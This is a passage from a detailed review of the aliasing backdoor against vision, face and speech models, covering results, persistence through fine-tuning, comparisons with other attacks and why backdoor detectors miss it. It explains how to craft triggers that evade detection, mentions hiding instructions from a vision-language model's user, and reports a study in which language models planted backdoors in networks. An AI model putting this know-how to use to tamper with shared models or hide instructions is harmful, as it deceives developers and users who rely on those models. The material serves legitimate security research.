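| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 79 / 88 | 88.8 / 94.5 | 1.68 / 1.08 | 16.6 | 69 |
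| ViT-S, Pets | 92 / 92 | 94.7 / 94.7 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 23.0 | 85 |
| ViT-S, Flowers | 95 / 97 | 97.9 / 99.0 | −0.08 / 0.04 | 20.6 | 86 |
| ViT-S, Caltech101 | 87 / 92 | 93.5 / 96.7 | 0.51 / 0.76 | 21.2 | 78 |
| ViT-S, Caltech256 | 86 / 91 | 94.4 / 100.0 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 21.6 | 83 |

The attack worked better on the vision transformer than on the ResNet-50 by every measure. It succeeded 86 to 97 per cent of the time on the transformer, against 70 to 88 per cent on the ResNet-50, and used fainter triggers. The transformer lost at most 0.76 points of accuracy, and on Flowers with fixed features the backdoored copy was slightly more accurate than the clean one. The ResNet-50 lost between 0.56 and 1.96 points, though few victims would find either model's loss suspicious.

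Many of the attack's failures came from classification errors by the victim's model. For ViT-S on Caltech256 after full-network fine-tuning, the success rate was 91 per cent and the enhanced rate was 100 per cent. If both figures describe the same 100 images, as the fractions suggest, all nine failures involved target photographs that the victim's model misclassified.

Each test used 100 images, so the individual figures are rough. A measured rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 71 to 87 per cent. Differences of a few points between datasets could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two models appears on all four datasets and is probably real. The table also covers only one backdoor per model, so it does not show how much success varies between backdoors.

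### Faces and spoken commands

For face recognition, Wei and colleagues backdoored FaceNet at half the aliasing intensity used in the image tests. They fine-tuned it to recognise 500 people, then disguised 100 photographs as other people chosen at random. The backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. They repeated the attack at four settings of λ, the weight of the penalty on visible change.

| PSNR (dB) | Success (%) | Enhanced success (%) | Clean model still reports source person (%) |
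|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 94 | 98.9 | 71 |
| 20.0 | 92 | 96.8 | 76 |
| 21.0 | 86 | 89.5 | 81 |
| 25.1 | 42 | 44.2 | 88 |

As the change to the photograph gets smaller, the success rate falls slowly at first and then steeply. Between the last two rows, the average squared change shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 and the success rate halves. An attacker who wants a high success rate therefore has to use triggers at around 20 decibels, where a clean model no longer recognises about a quarter of the people in the source photographs.

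For the speech test, Wei and colleagues hid each of ten commands, such as "open my door" and "call nine one one", in nine songs cut to the command's length. The backdoored Wav2Vec2 model transcribed the intended command in 93 per cent of the 90 recordings, with a word error rate of 1.4 per cent. On ordinary speech its word error rate was 17.8 per cent, 1.2 percentage points higher than a clean model's.

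The test conditions help explain the low error rate on the hidden commands. A speech synthesiser produced the commands, and Wei and colleagues used only those that the victim's model already transcribed correctly, so the 93 per cent corresponds to an enhanced success rate. The victim's system also included a language model, which favours likely word sequences and can repair small errors.

The triggers in the songs had about 1.6 times the power of the songs themselves across all frequencies up to 8 kilohertz. The attack puts most of the change at high frequencies, so below 4 kilohertz the songs had about three times the power of the triggers. Wei and colleagues say that the noise is prominent and resembles a poor transmission, but that the commands are hard to make out. They published recordings but report no listening test.

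The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "over 95%", which describes the best results rather than the typical ones. In the image table, only one of the sixteen plain success rates and four of the sixteen enhanced rates exceed 95 per cent. The best plain face rate and the speech result are both below 95 per cent, but the enhanced rates for the two strongest face attacks are above it. A smaller test, on a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes, reached 98.9 per cent.

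All these results come from one research group. No other group appears to have published a replication, although Wei and colleagues released their source code.

### Why fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

The image table shows that the backdoor survives full-network fine-tuning. Averaged over the four datasets, the attack's success rate on the ResNet-50 was 79 per cent with fixed features and 80 per cent after full-network fine-tuning. On ViT-S, the rates were 90 and 93 per cent. The largest drop was 13 points, for the ResNet-50 on Flowers, but the rate rose by 9 points on two other datasets.

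This evidence covers only image classifiers. In the face and speech tests, Wei and colleagues froze the part of the network that contains the backdoor, so fine-tuning could not remove it. The four image datasets are also small, with 2,040 to 15,360 training images, and a victim who trains longer on more data might change the first layer more.

Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons why the backdoor survives. The first is that gradients are smaller in early layers than in later ones. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the model's error, so early layers would change less. The second is that the backdoor barely harms performance on ordinary inputs, so it causes little error for training to correct. They offer both reasons as opinions and report no measurements of the gradients or of how much the first layer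 changed.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measured gradients in seven pre-trained models just before fine-tuning, and its results contradict the first reason for vision transformers. In those models, the first layer had much larger gradients than the rest of the network. In ResNets, the pattern depended on the pre-training optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The first layer of a ResNet had smaller gradients than the other layers after pre-training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but larger ones when the same architecture was pre-trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight.

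Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their image models with SGD, which gives the largest updates to the layers with the largest gradients. If ViT-S resembles the transformers that Kumar and colleagues measured, its backdoored layer received larger updates than the rest of the network. The attack on ViT-S still succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time, so small gradients are unlikely to explain why the backdoor survived best on that model.

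These measurements describe only the first step of fine-tuning. Studies that compare models before and after fine-tuning suggest that early layers keep most of what they learned in pre-training. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that representations in early layers hardly diverged from those of the pre-trained model. Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues adapted networks to five medical tasks in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022). They found that vision transformers reuse pre-trained features mainly in their early layers, while convolutional networks reuse them more evenly throughout. Neither study involved a backdoor, and a layer can keep its general function even if its weights shift enough to stop a precise trigger from working.

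The second reason fits the mathematics of the edited kernel better, and it can explain how the backdoor survives even large gradients. For a kernel w over a block v, the gradient of the error with respect to the weights is a multiple of v itself. Take the toy kernel that the attacker changed from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 1, 0). To undo the edit, training would have to raise the two outer weights and lower the middle one, a change in the direction (1, −2, 1). On the smooth block 10, 11, 12, the gradient's component in that direction is proportional to

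10 − 2 · 11 + 12 = 0.

However large the gradient is, it pushes all three weights up or down nearly together and does nothing to restore the original balance between them. On a block with a sharp edge, such as 10, 10, 40, the same sum is 30, so only fine detail, which most of a photograph lacks, pushes training to undo the edit. This argument is a deduction from the toy case, and comparing the first layer's weights before and after fine-tuning could test it.

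### What strengthens the attack and what it costs

The accuracy loss grows with the aliasing intensity. On Pets with fixed features, the ResNet-50 lost 0.58 points at an intensity of 0.55, 1.95 points at 0.92 and 4.01 points at 1.19. Wei and colleagues also made 50 backdoored copies of this network at different intensities and fine-tuned each on both Pets and Flowers. The correlation between intensity and accuracy was −0.96 on Pets and −0.95 on Flowers, where −1 is a perfect straight-line decline. All 50 copies came from the same network and the same pair of inducing samples, so the experiment shows that intensity predicts accuracy within one model but doesn't test whether it does so across models.

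At the same PSNR, the enhanced success rate rose with intensity for backdoors made from ordinary pictures, but the plain success rate did not. The weakest backdoor sometimes had a higher plain rate than stronger ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the lost accuracy, since a damaged model misclassifies more of the target samples.

The accuracy loss also depends on the model. Wei and colleagues backdoored seven networks at an intensity of about 1 and measured the loss on Pets. The table pairs networks that differ mainly in one respect.

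| What differs | Networks compared | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | ViT-S/16 at 224 and at 384 pixels | 2.73 and 0.48 |
| Pre-training data | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and on the larger ImageNet-21k | 4.04 and 1.67 |
| Number of weights | ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, both at 224 pixels | 2.73 and 2.22 |
| Number of layers | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 4.04 and 3.26 |
| Patch width | ViT-B with patches of 16 and of 8 pixels | 2.22 and 1.28 |

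Input size makes a large difference, and the larger version of ViT-S also gave the attacker higher success rates and fainter triggers. This is probably because enlarging a photograph makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the edited kernel distorts ordinary inputs less. Larger inputs also tend to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks, and Wei and colleagues warn that the trend towards them makes the attack more dangerous.

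The evidence on stride is weaker. Wei and colleagues expected larger strides to help the attacker, because a layer that subsamples more coarsely discards more information. They replaced the first layer of a ResNet-18 with 3 × 3 kernels at strides from 2 to 7 and compared triggers that reached an enhanced success rate of 90 per cent. Strides above 4 allowed fainter triggers. But a 3 × 3 kernel that moves more than three pixels at a time skips some pixels. At a stride of 7 it reads only 9 pixels in every 49, and an attacker can change the other 40 freely even without a backdoor. Vision transformers have no such gaps. Enlarging the test images from 32 to 384 pixels also made them unusually smooth.

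Their comparison of real transformers gave the opposite result. ViT-B had a higher enhanced success rate and a smaller accuracy loss with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel patches. Wei and colleagues suggest that smaller patches let the network extract finer detail and so perform better overall. Stride alone therefore cannot explain why ViT-S was easier to attack than the ResNet-50. Those two networks also differ in architecture, input size and pre-training data.

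### How visible the triggers are

Wei and colleagues call the triggers sufficiently stealthy, but their measurements only partly support this. In the main image tests, the typical change to a pixel was about 33 to 38 brightness steps for the ResNet-50 and 18 to 24 for ViT-S. They describe the result as noise-like artefacts. Someone looking at such an image may well notice that something is wrong without being able to tell what the attacker intended.

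Several other backdoors use much fainter triggers. *BEAGLE* (2023), a forensic study of backdoor attacks, lists 38.7 decibels for WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and 29.5 for an attack called Invisible. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports 41.8 decibels, so its average squared change is about a hundred times smaller than a typical ViT-S trigger's. Those attackers train the network to react to a faint pattern, whereas an aliasing trigger has to replace most of the first layer's output for each new input, which takes a larger change.

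However, PSNR is a poor guide to what people notice, because it averages the change over the whole image. A conspicuous patch can score the same as faint noise everywhere. *BEAGLE* reports a PSNR of 22.7 decibels for BadNets, which stamps a plainly visible patch on the image. That is better than most triggers scored in the main image tests.

The check with a clean model tests more directly whether the source remains recognisable. In the main image tests, the clean model assigned 23 to 35 per cent of the ResNet-50 images and 14 to 22 per cent of the ViT-S images to a class other than the source's. Part of this is ordinary error, since clean models misclassified between 1 and 11 per cent of unaltered test images, depending on the dataset and the fine-tuning. The trigger caused the rest. Wei and colleagues do not report which classes the clean model chose instead. If it often chose the target's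 class, the images contained recognisable features of the target, whereas scattered answers would suggest noise. They also report no test of how often people notice a trigger or mistake the source for something else.

Wei and colleagues also do not report whether triggers survive JPEG compression, printing or being photographed. They computed each trigger for exact pixel values at the network's own input size. Many applications compress or resize uploaded pictures, and a face recogniser at a door takes its own photograph. Both can alter the pixels on which the trigger depends. In their tests with image filters, triggers designed without the filter in mind mostly failed.

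## How it differs from image-scaling attacks, adversarial examples and other backdoors

Many applications shrink an uploaded picture before passing it to a network, and careless shrinking causes aliasing, as a strided layer does. Attackers used this resizing step to hide pictures several years before anyone edited a network's first layer for a similar purpose. They could also already fool networks that nobody had tampered with and plant backdoors by several other methods. How much danger the aliasing backdoor adds depends on what the edit can do that these older attacks could not.

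### Image-scaling attacks

An image-scaling attack hides one picture inside another. If the software shrinks a photograph by keeping every sixteenth pixel in each direction, without filtering first, an attacker can take a large photograph of a cat and overwrite just those pixels with a small photograph of a dog. A person who opens the file sees a cat with a faint scatter of odd pixels, but the network receives the photograph of the dog. Xiao and colleagues presented such attacks at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019. A year later, Quiring, Klein and colleagues developed their account of pixel weights to explain why the attacks succeed and how to prevent them.

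Image-scaling attacks can also hide poisoned training data. The training pictures look normal at full size, but the network learns from the different, smaller pictures that appear when they are shrunk. In principle, an attacker could use the same method to hide written instructions from the user of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, if the software shrinks each picture before the model processes it.

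The aliasing backdoor moves this idea from the software around the network into the network itself. An image-scaling attacker only needs to know how the application shrinks pictures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, note that the attack works whatever the classifier's architecture. A developer can prevent image-scaling attacks by switching to a scaling routine that averages properly. An aliasing backdoor works even if the resizing is faultless, but only in models built from the attacker's weights.

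After an image-scaling attack, anyone can open the shrunken picture and see the dog. The aliasing backdoor leaves no such picture, because the imitation appears only in the numbers that the first layer outputs.

### Why an ordinary strided layer resists the trick

Wei and colleagues argue that mixing neighbouring pixels protects an unedited strided layer from this trick, but this is true only of some kernels. The following invented example uses a stride of 2 and two kernels, one that averages each pair of pixels and one that subtracts the first pixel of each pair from the second.

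| Input | Averages | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Flat area: 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fine pattern: 96, 104, 96, 104, 96, 104 | 100, 100, 100 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Slope: 100, 108, 116, 124, 132, 140 | 104, 120, 136 | 8, 8, 8 |

The averaging kernel removes the fine pattern completely, as Wei and colleagues' explanation predicts, but the subtracting kernel lets it through. The subtracting kernel gives the same output for a pattern of four brightness steps on a flat area as for a slope that climbs 40 steps.

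Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba demonstrated this on a picture, using a toy system that computes horizontal differences and then subsamples, with no training and no backdoor. They added a fine pattern that changed each colour value by at most 16 of 255 steps. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the system's output was completely different. They point out that an attacker can also change the pixels the stride skips to help disguise the attack.

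A convolution alone therefore does not block the trick. Most of the protection comes from combining different kernels. Here the averaging kernel gives different outputs for the fine pattern and the slope, so the only way to match the slope's output under both kernels is to turn the flat area into the slope.

Real first layers contain many more kernels. ResNet-50's has 64, so it turns about 151,000 colour values into about 803,000 numbers. An attacker who targets this strided layer has more conditions to meet than colour values to change, so matching the layer's output for the target exactly will generally turn the picture into the target. Shrinking a picture by 16 in each direction leaves one number for every 256, which gives an attacker who targets the resizing step many free pixels and few conditions to meet.

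The edit in an aliasing backdoor keeps all the kernels but can shift their heavy weights towards the same pixels, so a smaller change to a picture can come close to satisfying all the conditions. Vision transformers may be easier to attack even before the edit. ViT-S turns the 768 colour values of each patch into 384 numbers, so even in an unedited copy, at least half of the independent ways a patch can vary have no effect on these numbers. That may be another reason the attack worked better on ViT-S than on ResNet-50.

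### What the edit adds to an adversarial example

If an ordinary first layer only partly resists the attack, an attacker might not need a backdoor. Adversarial examples fool unmodified networks, and some methods for making them also match a layer's output to its output for a target image.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a model without the edit. They fine-tuned all layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and ran the usual trigger calculation. It succeeded in 31.87 per cent of cases on this clean model and 98.90 per cent on a backdoored copy. The average PSNR was almost identical, at 22.3 and 22.4 decibels respectively, and each trigger took about two seconds to compute on either model. Even if the test used only about a hundred pictures, as their main image tests did, a gap of 67 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

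The attack also succeeds almost 32 per cent of the time on the clean model, whereas a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy on ten classes puts only about 0.5 per cent of ordinary pictures into any particular wrong class. An attacker can therefore often exploit an untouched public model without persuading anyone to download anything. The backdoor accounts for only 67 percentage points of the 98.90 per cent success rate.

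However, the equal PSNR makes the attack on the clean model look better than it is. Its triggers varied much more in faintness from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 5.0 decibels, compared with 1.4 for the backdoored model. Wei and colleagues also report that its altered pictures looked much worse, with features of the target visible in them. This difference between clean and backdoored models also suggests a way to detect the backdoor.

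The test isolates the effect of the edit but does not show the best an attacker could do without one. It matches the output of the first layer, where a clean network still retains most of the picture. Later layers discard more detail, so matching one of them might succeed more often on a clean model, but Wei and colleagues did not include such an attack in their comparison.

An attacker who has the victim's finished model can attack it far more effectively without a backdoor. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly refines a small change to the picture. They reduced the model's accuracy from 93.6 per cent to zero with changes of at most 8 brightness steps. Changes of that size have a PSNR of at least 30 decibels, which makes them much fainter than the aliasing triggers.

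That attack had the advantage of using the target model's exact weights, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The aliasing attacker has only the pre-trained model and wants a particular answer. The backdoor's main benefit is therefore control over the answer of a model the attacker has never seen.

The two attacks also mislead the network at different points. An adversarial example can barely change the first layer's output, with later layers magnifying the small difference into a wrong answer. An aliasing trigger makes the first layer's output resemble the target's, and the later layers correctly classify what they receive. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish their triggers from attacks that exploit "non-robust features", faint patterns that help a network classify pictures but mean nothing to people. Making the later layers more robust cannot help if the first layer's output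 for the trigger exactly matches its output for the target.

### Aliasing in ordinary adversarial examples

Some adversarial examples may also exploit aliasing. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks with more aliasing tend to be easier to attack, and that networks trained to resist attacks tend to alias less, especially in their earlier layers. Because this correlation does not show that aliasing causes the weakness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reduced the aliasing and measured how well the networks withstood attacks.

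They added low-pass filters where a network subsamples. They also changed the activation function, which sets negative values to zero between layers, because such sharp cut-offs create new fine detail that can alias too. They compared the modified networks with ordinary ones and with adversarially trained ones, whose training set includes adversarial examples with their correct labels. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks. Attack strength is the largest change to any colour value, which by the usual convention means steps out of 255.

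| Network | No attack (%) | Strength 2 (%) | Strength 4 (%) | Strength 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur applied to the input only | 90.8 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Reduced aliasing throughout | 87.4 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |
| Adversarial training and reduced aliasing in early layers | 83.0 | 74.2 | 62.6 | 39.5 |

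Reducing aliasing throughout the network raised accuracy against weak attacks, at strength 2, from 12 to 62 per cent. At strength 8, the network still failed almost completely, while adversarial training kept accuracy at 42 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes and larger images, reducing aliasing lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by 18 points and left it with only 0.3 per cent accuracy at strength 8.

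Subsampling does not explain all of the improvement either. On ResNet-50, the filters alone performed clearly worse than the filters combined with the new activation function. That function prevents at least 60 per cent of the values in each channel from being set to zero, which could make a network more stable for reasons unrelated to its strides.

The experiments support the claim that aliasing contributes to adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is the main cause. This agrees with Ribeiro and Schön, who found only slightly more aliasing in adversarial examples than in ordinary pictures. Adding the anti-aliasing measures to adversarial training did clearly help against attacks that limit the total change to a picture rather than the change to each value. At strength 8, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22 to 38 per cent.

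These results help explain why the unedited ResNet-18 was already vulnerable in about a third of cases. Ordinary networks have some aliasing that attackers can exploit, and the aliasing backdoor's edit adds much more.

### Backdoors with a stored trigger

Most backdoors teach a network a new response. In BadNets, the standard example, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training pictures and labels them all as one class, so the network learns to associate the patch with that class. A clean network would ignore the patch. An aliasing backdoor makes an existing weakness much easier to exploit, without storing a trigger or a class.

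Abbasi and colleagues describe other attacks that share features of both backdoors and adversarial examples. The Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each picture. AdvTrojan requires both a poisoned model and a specially computed change to the input, which makes it the closest of these in structure to the aliasing backdoor. Unlike both, the aliasing backdoor doesn't require the attacker to train any network.

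Wei and colleagues compared their attack with three established backdoors on the same ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 task. The attacker's requirements differ considerably:

- BadNets assumes that the attacker can poison the victim's own training data.
- TrojanNet adds a small separate branch to the network, which recognises the trigger.
- Latent Backdoor ties a trigger to the network's internal description of one class, which the attacker must know the victim will use.

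| Attack | Time to insert | Accuracy loss (points) | Success in its original setting (%) | Success after full-network fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.7 hours | 2.34 | 99.54 | 23.52 |
| TrojanNet | 1 minute | 0.10 | 100.00 | 0.54 |
| Latent Backdoor | 3 hours | 5.33 | 95.41 | 24.27 |
| Aliasing backdoor | 14 seconds | 0.37 | 98.90 | 98.90 |

The aliasing backdoor's two figures are identical because they come from a single measurement, as full-network fine-tuning is its original setting in this test. After fine-tuning, TrojanNet's result is about the rate at which a model with 95 per cent accuracy would choose the target class by mistake, so its trigger had stopped working completely. BadNets and Latent Backdoor kept some of their effect.

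The last column favours the aliasing backdoor because it applies conditions that the other attacks were not designed for. A BadNets attacker poisons the victim's training data and has no reason to expect another 20 epochs (complete passes) of training on clean data afterwards. Latent Backdoor was designed for victims who freeze the early layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an even steeper fall for it, from 99 per cent to zero, when the victim fine-tunes every layer. The comparison is good evidence that these attacks are poorly suited to a victim who fine-tunes a whole network on clean data, but it does not show that they are weaker in the situations they were designed for.

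The stored triggers also have practical advantages. An attacker can reuse a patch on any picture without computing anything, and the three rival attacks all had a PSNR above 30 decibels. A patch can also be a physical object. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts worked as triggers in front of a camera, although the results depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality. An aliasing trigger depends on exact pixel values, so it suits an attacker who can submit a digital file. However, the aliasing attacker can choose any class, while each rival backdoor in the comparison reached only one.

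### Backdoors in the architecture

TrojanNet alters the architecture as well as the weights. Its extra branch appears in the model's list of layers, and Wei and colleagues note that a user can find it by checking the architecture against its specification. An aliasing backdoor passes this check because even the stride it exploits is part of the official design.

Fine-tuning can destroy TrojanNet's branch because the branch contains trainable weights. An attacker could instead build a backdoor entirely from fixed operations, such as a rule that detects a pattern and adds a signal to the output. Fine-tuning could not change these operations. Even retraining from random weights would leave them in place, though the new weights might respond to their signal differently. By contrast, replacing the first layer's weights with random ones would erase an aliasing backdoor, because the attacker's edit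 exists only in those weights.

A backdoor in the architecture works only if the victim uses the attacker's version of it. Loading the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture would exclude the attacker's extra operations, but it would not stop an aliasing backdoor.

### Editing weights without training

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) also plants a backdoor by editing weights. It makes vision transformers assign pictures with certain small patches to a class chosen in advance. In its basic tests on three transformers, the attack succeeded in at least 99.85 per cent of cases and lowered accuracy by between 0.47 and 1.32 points. The edit took about three milliseconds. A more elaborate version activates only when at least two of three patches are present.

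*DF-LoGiT* claims to be the first truly data-free backdoor attack on vision transformers, meaning it needs no training data, substitute data, fine-tuning or change to the architecture. Its survey of earlier work does not mention the aliasing backdoor, which Wei and colleagues had demonstrated on vision transformers three years earlier. Their attack also works without training the network or changing its architecture, though its short search uses two inputs, which can be random noise.

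The claim to be first therefore holds only under the strict definition in *DF-LoGiT*, which rules out every kind of input and optimisation. Wei and colleagues define "data-free" more loosely, and by their definition their attack came first. The difference matters little to a victim, since neither attacker needs the victim's data and both can finish within minutes.

The two attacks differ more in whether they still work after a victim adapts the model to a new task. *DF-LoGiT* fixes the target class during the edit and uses the weights of the model's last layer to push the output towards that class. Its main tests keep the original ImageNet classes. Adapting the model normally involves replacing the last layer, and the attacker's signal might then favour a different class or none. Replacing the last layer does not affect an aliasing backdoor.

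Language models can now write some weight edits themselves. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to plant backdoors in three small networks. The language models could inspect the weights but could not run the networks or use examples from the task. All five succeeded on a simple digit recogniser, but only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on both of the others, a ResNet-18 and a language model with half a billion weights. The instructions specified a fixed trigger and a fixed class, so the study doesn't show whether a language model could create an aliasing backdoor. It does suggest that tampering with shared weights will require less expertise.

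These edits can be very small. One successful edit changed six weights in the digit recogniser, and another changed 0.02 per cent of the weights in the small language model. An aliasing backdoor in the first layer of a ResNet-50 is similarly small, since that layer holds about 9,400 of the network's 26 million weights, or 0.04 per cent.

### Backdoors designed for reused models

Other recent attacks, like the aliasing backdoor, are designed to survive what victims do to a downloaded model. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that is dormant in the pre-trained model and becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data. Testing the downloaded model with the attacker's trigger therefore produces little or no response. An aliasing backdoor has no dormant stage, so a defender can look for it as soon as the model is available.

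To prepare a dormant backdoor, the attacker needs data resembling the victim's and must anticipate the class to target. Jin and colleagues tested this with two collections of aerial pictures, one for the attacker and one for the victim. They chose "parking lot" as the target class because it occurs in both. After the victim had fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50, the trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87 per cent of pictures from other classes. The best of four earlier attacks achieved 18 per cent. The aliasing backdoor was not among those four, so the study does not show whether it or the dormant backdoor would work better against the same victim.

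Some victims do not keep the downloaded weights, but use knowledge distillation to train a new network, the student, to imitate the answers of the downloaded one, the teacher. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found that this removes ordinary backdoors. A BadNets trigger patch succeeded in 99.11 per cent of cases on the teacher but 0.11 per cent on the student. The student never learns how the teacher responds to the patch, because the clean pictures used for distillation do not contain it.

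Lee and colleagues avoid this by using triggers that occur naturally in clean pictures, and call the resulting backdoors support-persistent. In their main tests, between 94.83 and 98.96 per cent of attacks succeeded on the students, though they report "above 96%" in their abstract. The success rate fell to zero when the distillation pictures left out the target class. The attacker must also control the teacher's original training, which requires far more access than editing a public model.

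An aliasing backdoor would probably not survive distillation, because the student learns its own first layer and the teacher's outputs on ordinary images carry almost no information about the edited kernels. Wei and colleagues did not test this. But a student that starts with a copy of the teacher's first layer would inherit the edit.

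## Detectors that look for a trigger or a triggered input

A developer who distrusts a downloaded model can run a backdoor detector. Some detectors examine the model to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. Others examine an application's inputs to find any that carry a trigger. Wei and colleagues tested two detectors of the first kind, Neural Cleanse and ABS, and one of the second kind, SentiNet, and none of them detected the aliasing backdoor.

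The designers of these tools assumed that a backdoor has one fixed trigger and one target class. In conference slides on Neural Cleanse, Wang gives the example of a network that reads every road sign carrying a certain mark as a speed limit. An aliasing backdoor doesn't fit this assumption, because the attacker computes a new trigger for each input and can aim at any class. This difference could explain all three failures, but each detector depends on the assumption in a different way.

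### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach. If a network has a BadNets backdoor for "cat", adding the small trigger patch is enough to make it classify any picture as a cat, while a clean network would require a large change to the pictures.

For each class, the detector searches for a single trigger that sends all available clean pictures to that class. The trigger consists of a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

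x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.

The search keeps the sum of the mask values, s, as small as it can, so s roughly counts the pixels that the trigger overwrites. The detector then checks whether any class has an exceptionally small s. It measures this with an anomaly index,

a = |s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where the median covers all classes of the model and MAD is the median distance of the classes from that median. A class with a small trigger and an index above 2 counts as a backdoor's target.

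Suppose a clean model with five classes has trigger sizes of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest trigger has an index of 20 / 14.8, or about 1.3, and the detector does not flag it. If a BadNets backdoor reduces the smallest trigger from 80 to 30, its index rises to 4.7 and the detector finds the target class.

Now suppose a different change to the model halves all five sizes, to 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The median and the MAD also halve, and the smallest trigger still has an index of 1.3. The index compares classes only with each other, so it cannot be used to detect a change that scales all the sizes equally.

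Wei and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a ResNet-18 with the aliasing backdoor, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and on a clean counterpart. The reconstructed triggers were generally smaller in the backdoored model, but no class was an outlier in either model. The same happened with a ResNet-50 and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, in which the most common class has 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. No class was an outlier in the backdoored model on CIFAR-10 either.

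The smaller triggers show that the search picked up some effect of the edit, even though it was looking for a fixed trigger that the attacker never made. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction partly activates the aliasing. This fits the mathematics of the edited kernel, which lets fewer pixels control the layer's output, so a trigger that must work on every picture can also use fewer pixels. Neural Cleanse therefore fails here because it assumes a single target class. Its assumption of a fixed trigger probably weakens the signal without removing it.

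A defender could in principle use the difference in trigger size to detect a backdoor, but only with a clean model for comparison. The fairest comparison is a clean copy of the same pre-trained model with the same fine-tuning, but a developer who had that copy would not need the suspicious one. Other clean models would give a rougher standard, since trigger size also depends on the architecture, the data and the training. Wei and colleagues compared one backdoored model with one clean model at a time, so their results do not show how much trigger size varies among clean models.

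### ABS

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) sets the output of one inner neuron at a time to a range of levels and records how the score for each class changes. If a neuron strongly raises the score of one class whatever the input, ABS tries to construct a trigger that activates that neuron. It then measures how often adding the trigger to clean pictures makes the network assign them to that class, and flags the network as backdoored if the rate is high.

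In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) report that their original tests had detection rates above 90 per cent in most cases, with only one sample input per class. They also report that ABS substantially outperforms Neural Cleanse, which needs many inputs and works well only on small triggers.

Wei and colleagues ran ABS in the same setting as Neural Cleanse, on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. No reconstructed trigger reached a success rate of 40 per cent in either the backdoored or the clean model. Other researchers set the alarm threshold for ABS at 88 per cent.

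ABS fails here because it needs a neuron that represents the attacker's class. Training on poisoned images tends to create one, but the aliasing edit changes only the first layer and involves no classes. Stimulating neurons one by one should therefore find only what it would find in a clean network.

An experiment on a different backdoor supports this reading. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues planted a backdoor in an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing the picture's content, called an embedding. The backdoor gave every triggered picture an embedding similar to that of a photograph of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then built classifiers for three tasks on top of the encoder and ran both detectors on each one.

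| Task | Does the task include the target class? | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) | Success of ABS's trigger (alarm above 88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 100% |
| STL-10, animals and vehicles | No | 1.23 | 44% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 36% |

Both detectors found the backdoor only when the victim's task contained the attacker's class, and even then Neural Cleanse barely detected it. On the other two tasks, ABS's triggers succeeded 36 and 44 per cent of the time, close to the maximum of 40 per cent in Wei and colleagues' test. ABS seems to produce rates at this level when none of the victim's classes has a stored trigger.

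However, a missed aliasing backdoor can do more harm. An attacker using the backdoor in Feng and colleagues' encoder can only produce house numbers, so a developer who builds a traffic-sign reader on that encoder has little to fear. If the developer instead uses a model with an aliasing backdoor, every class is exposed, even though both detectors give the same reassuring result.

### SentiNet

SentiNet examines each input with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer. SentiNet then cuts out the marked region, pastes it onto a set of clean pictures and counts how many of them the network now assigns to the original input's class.

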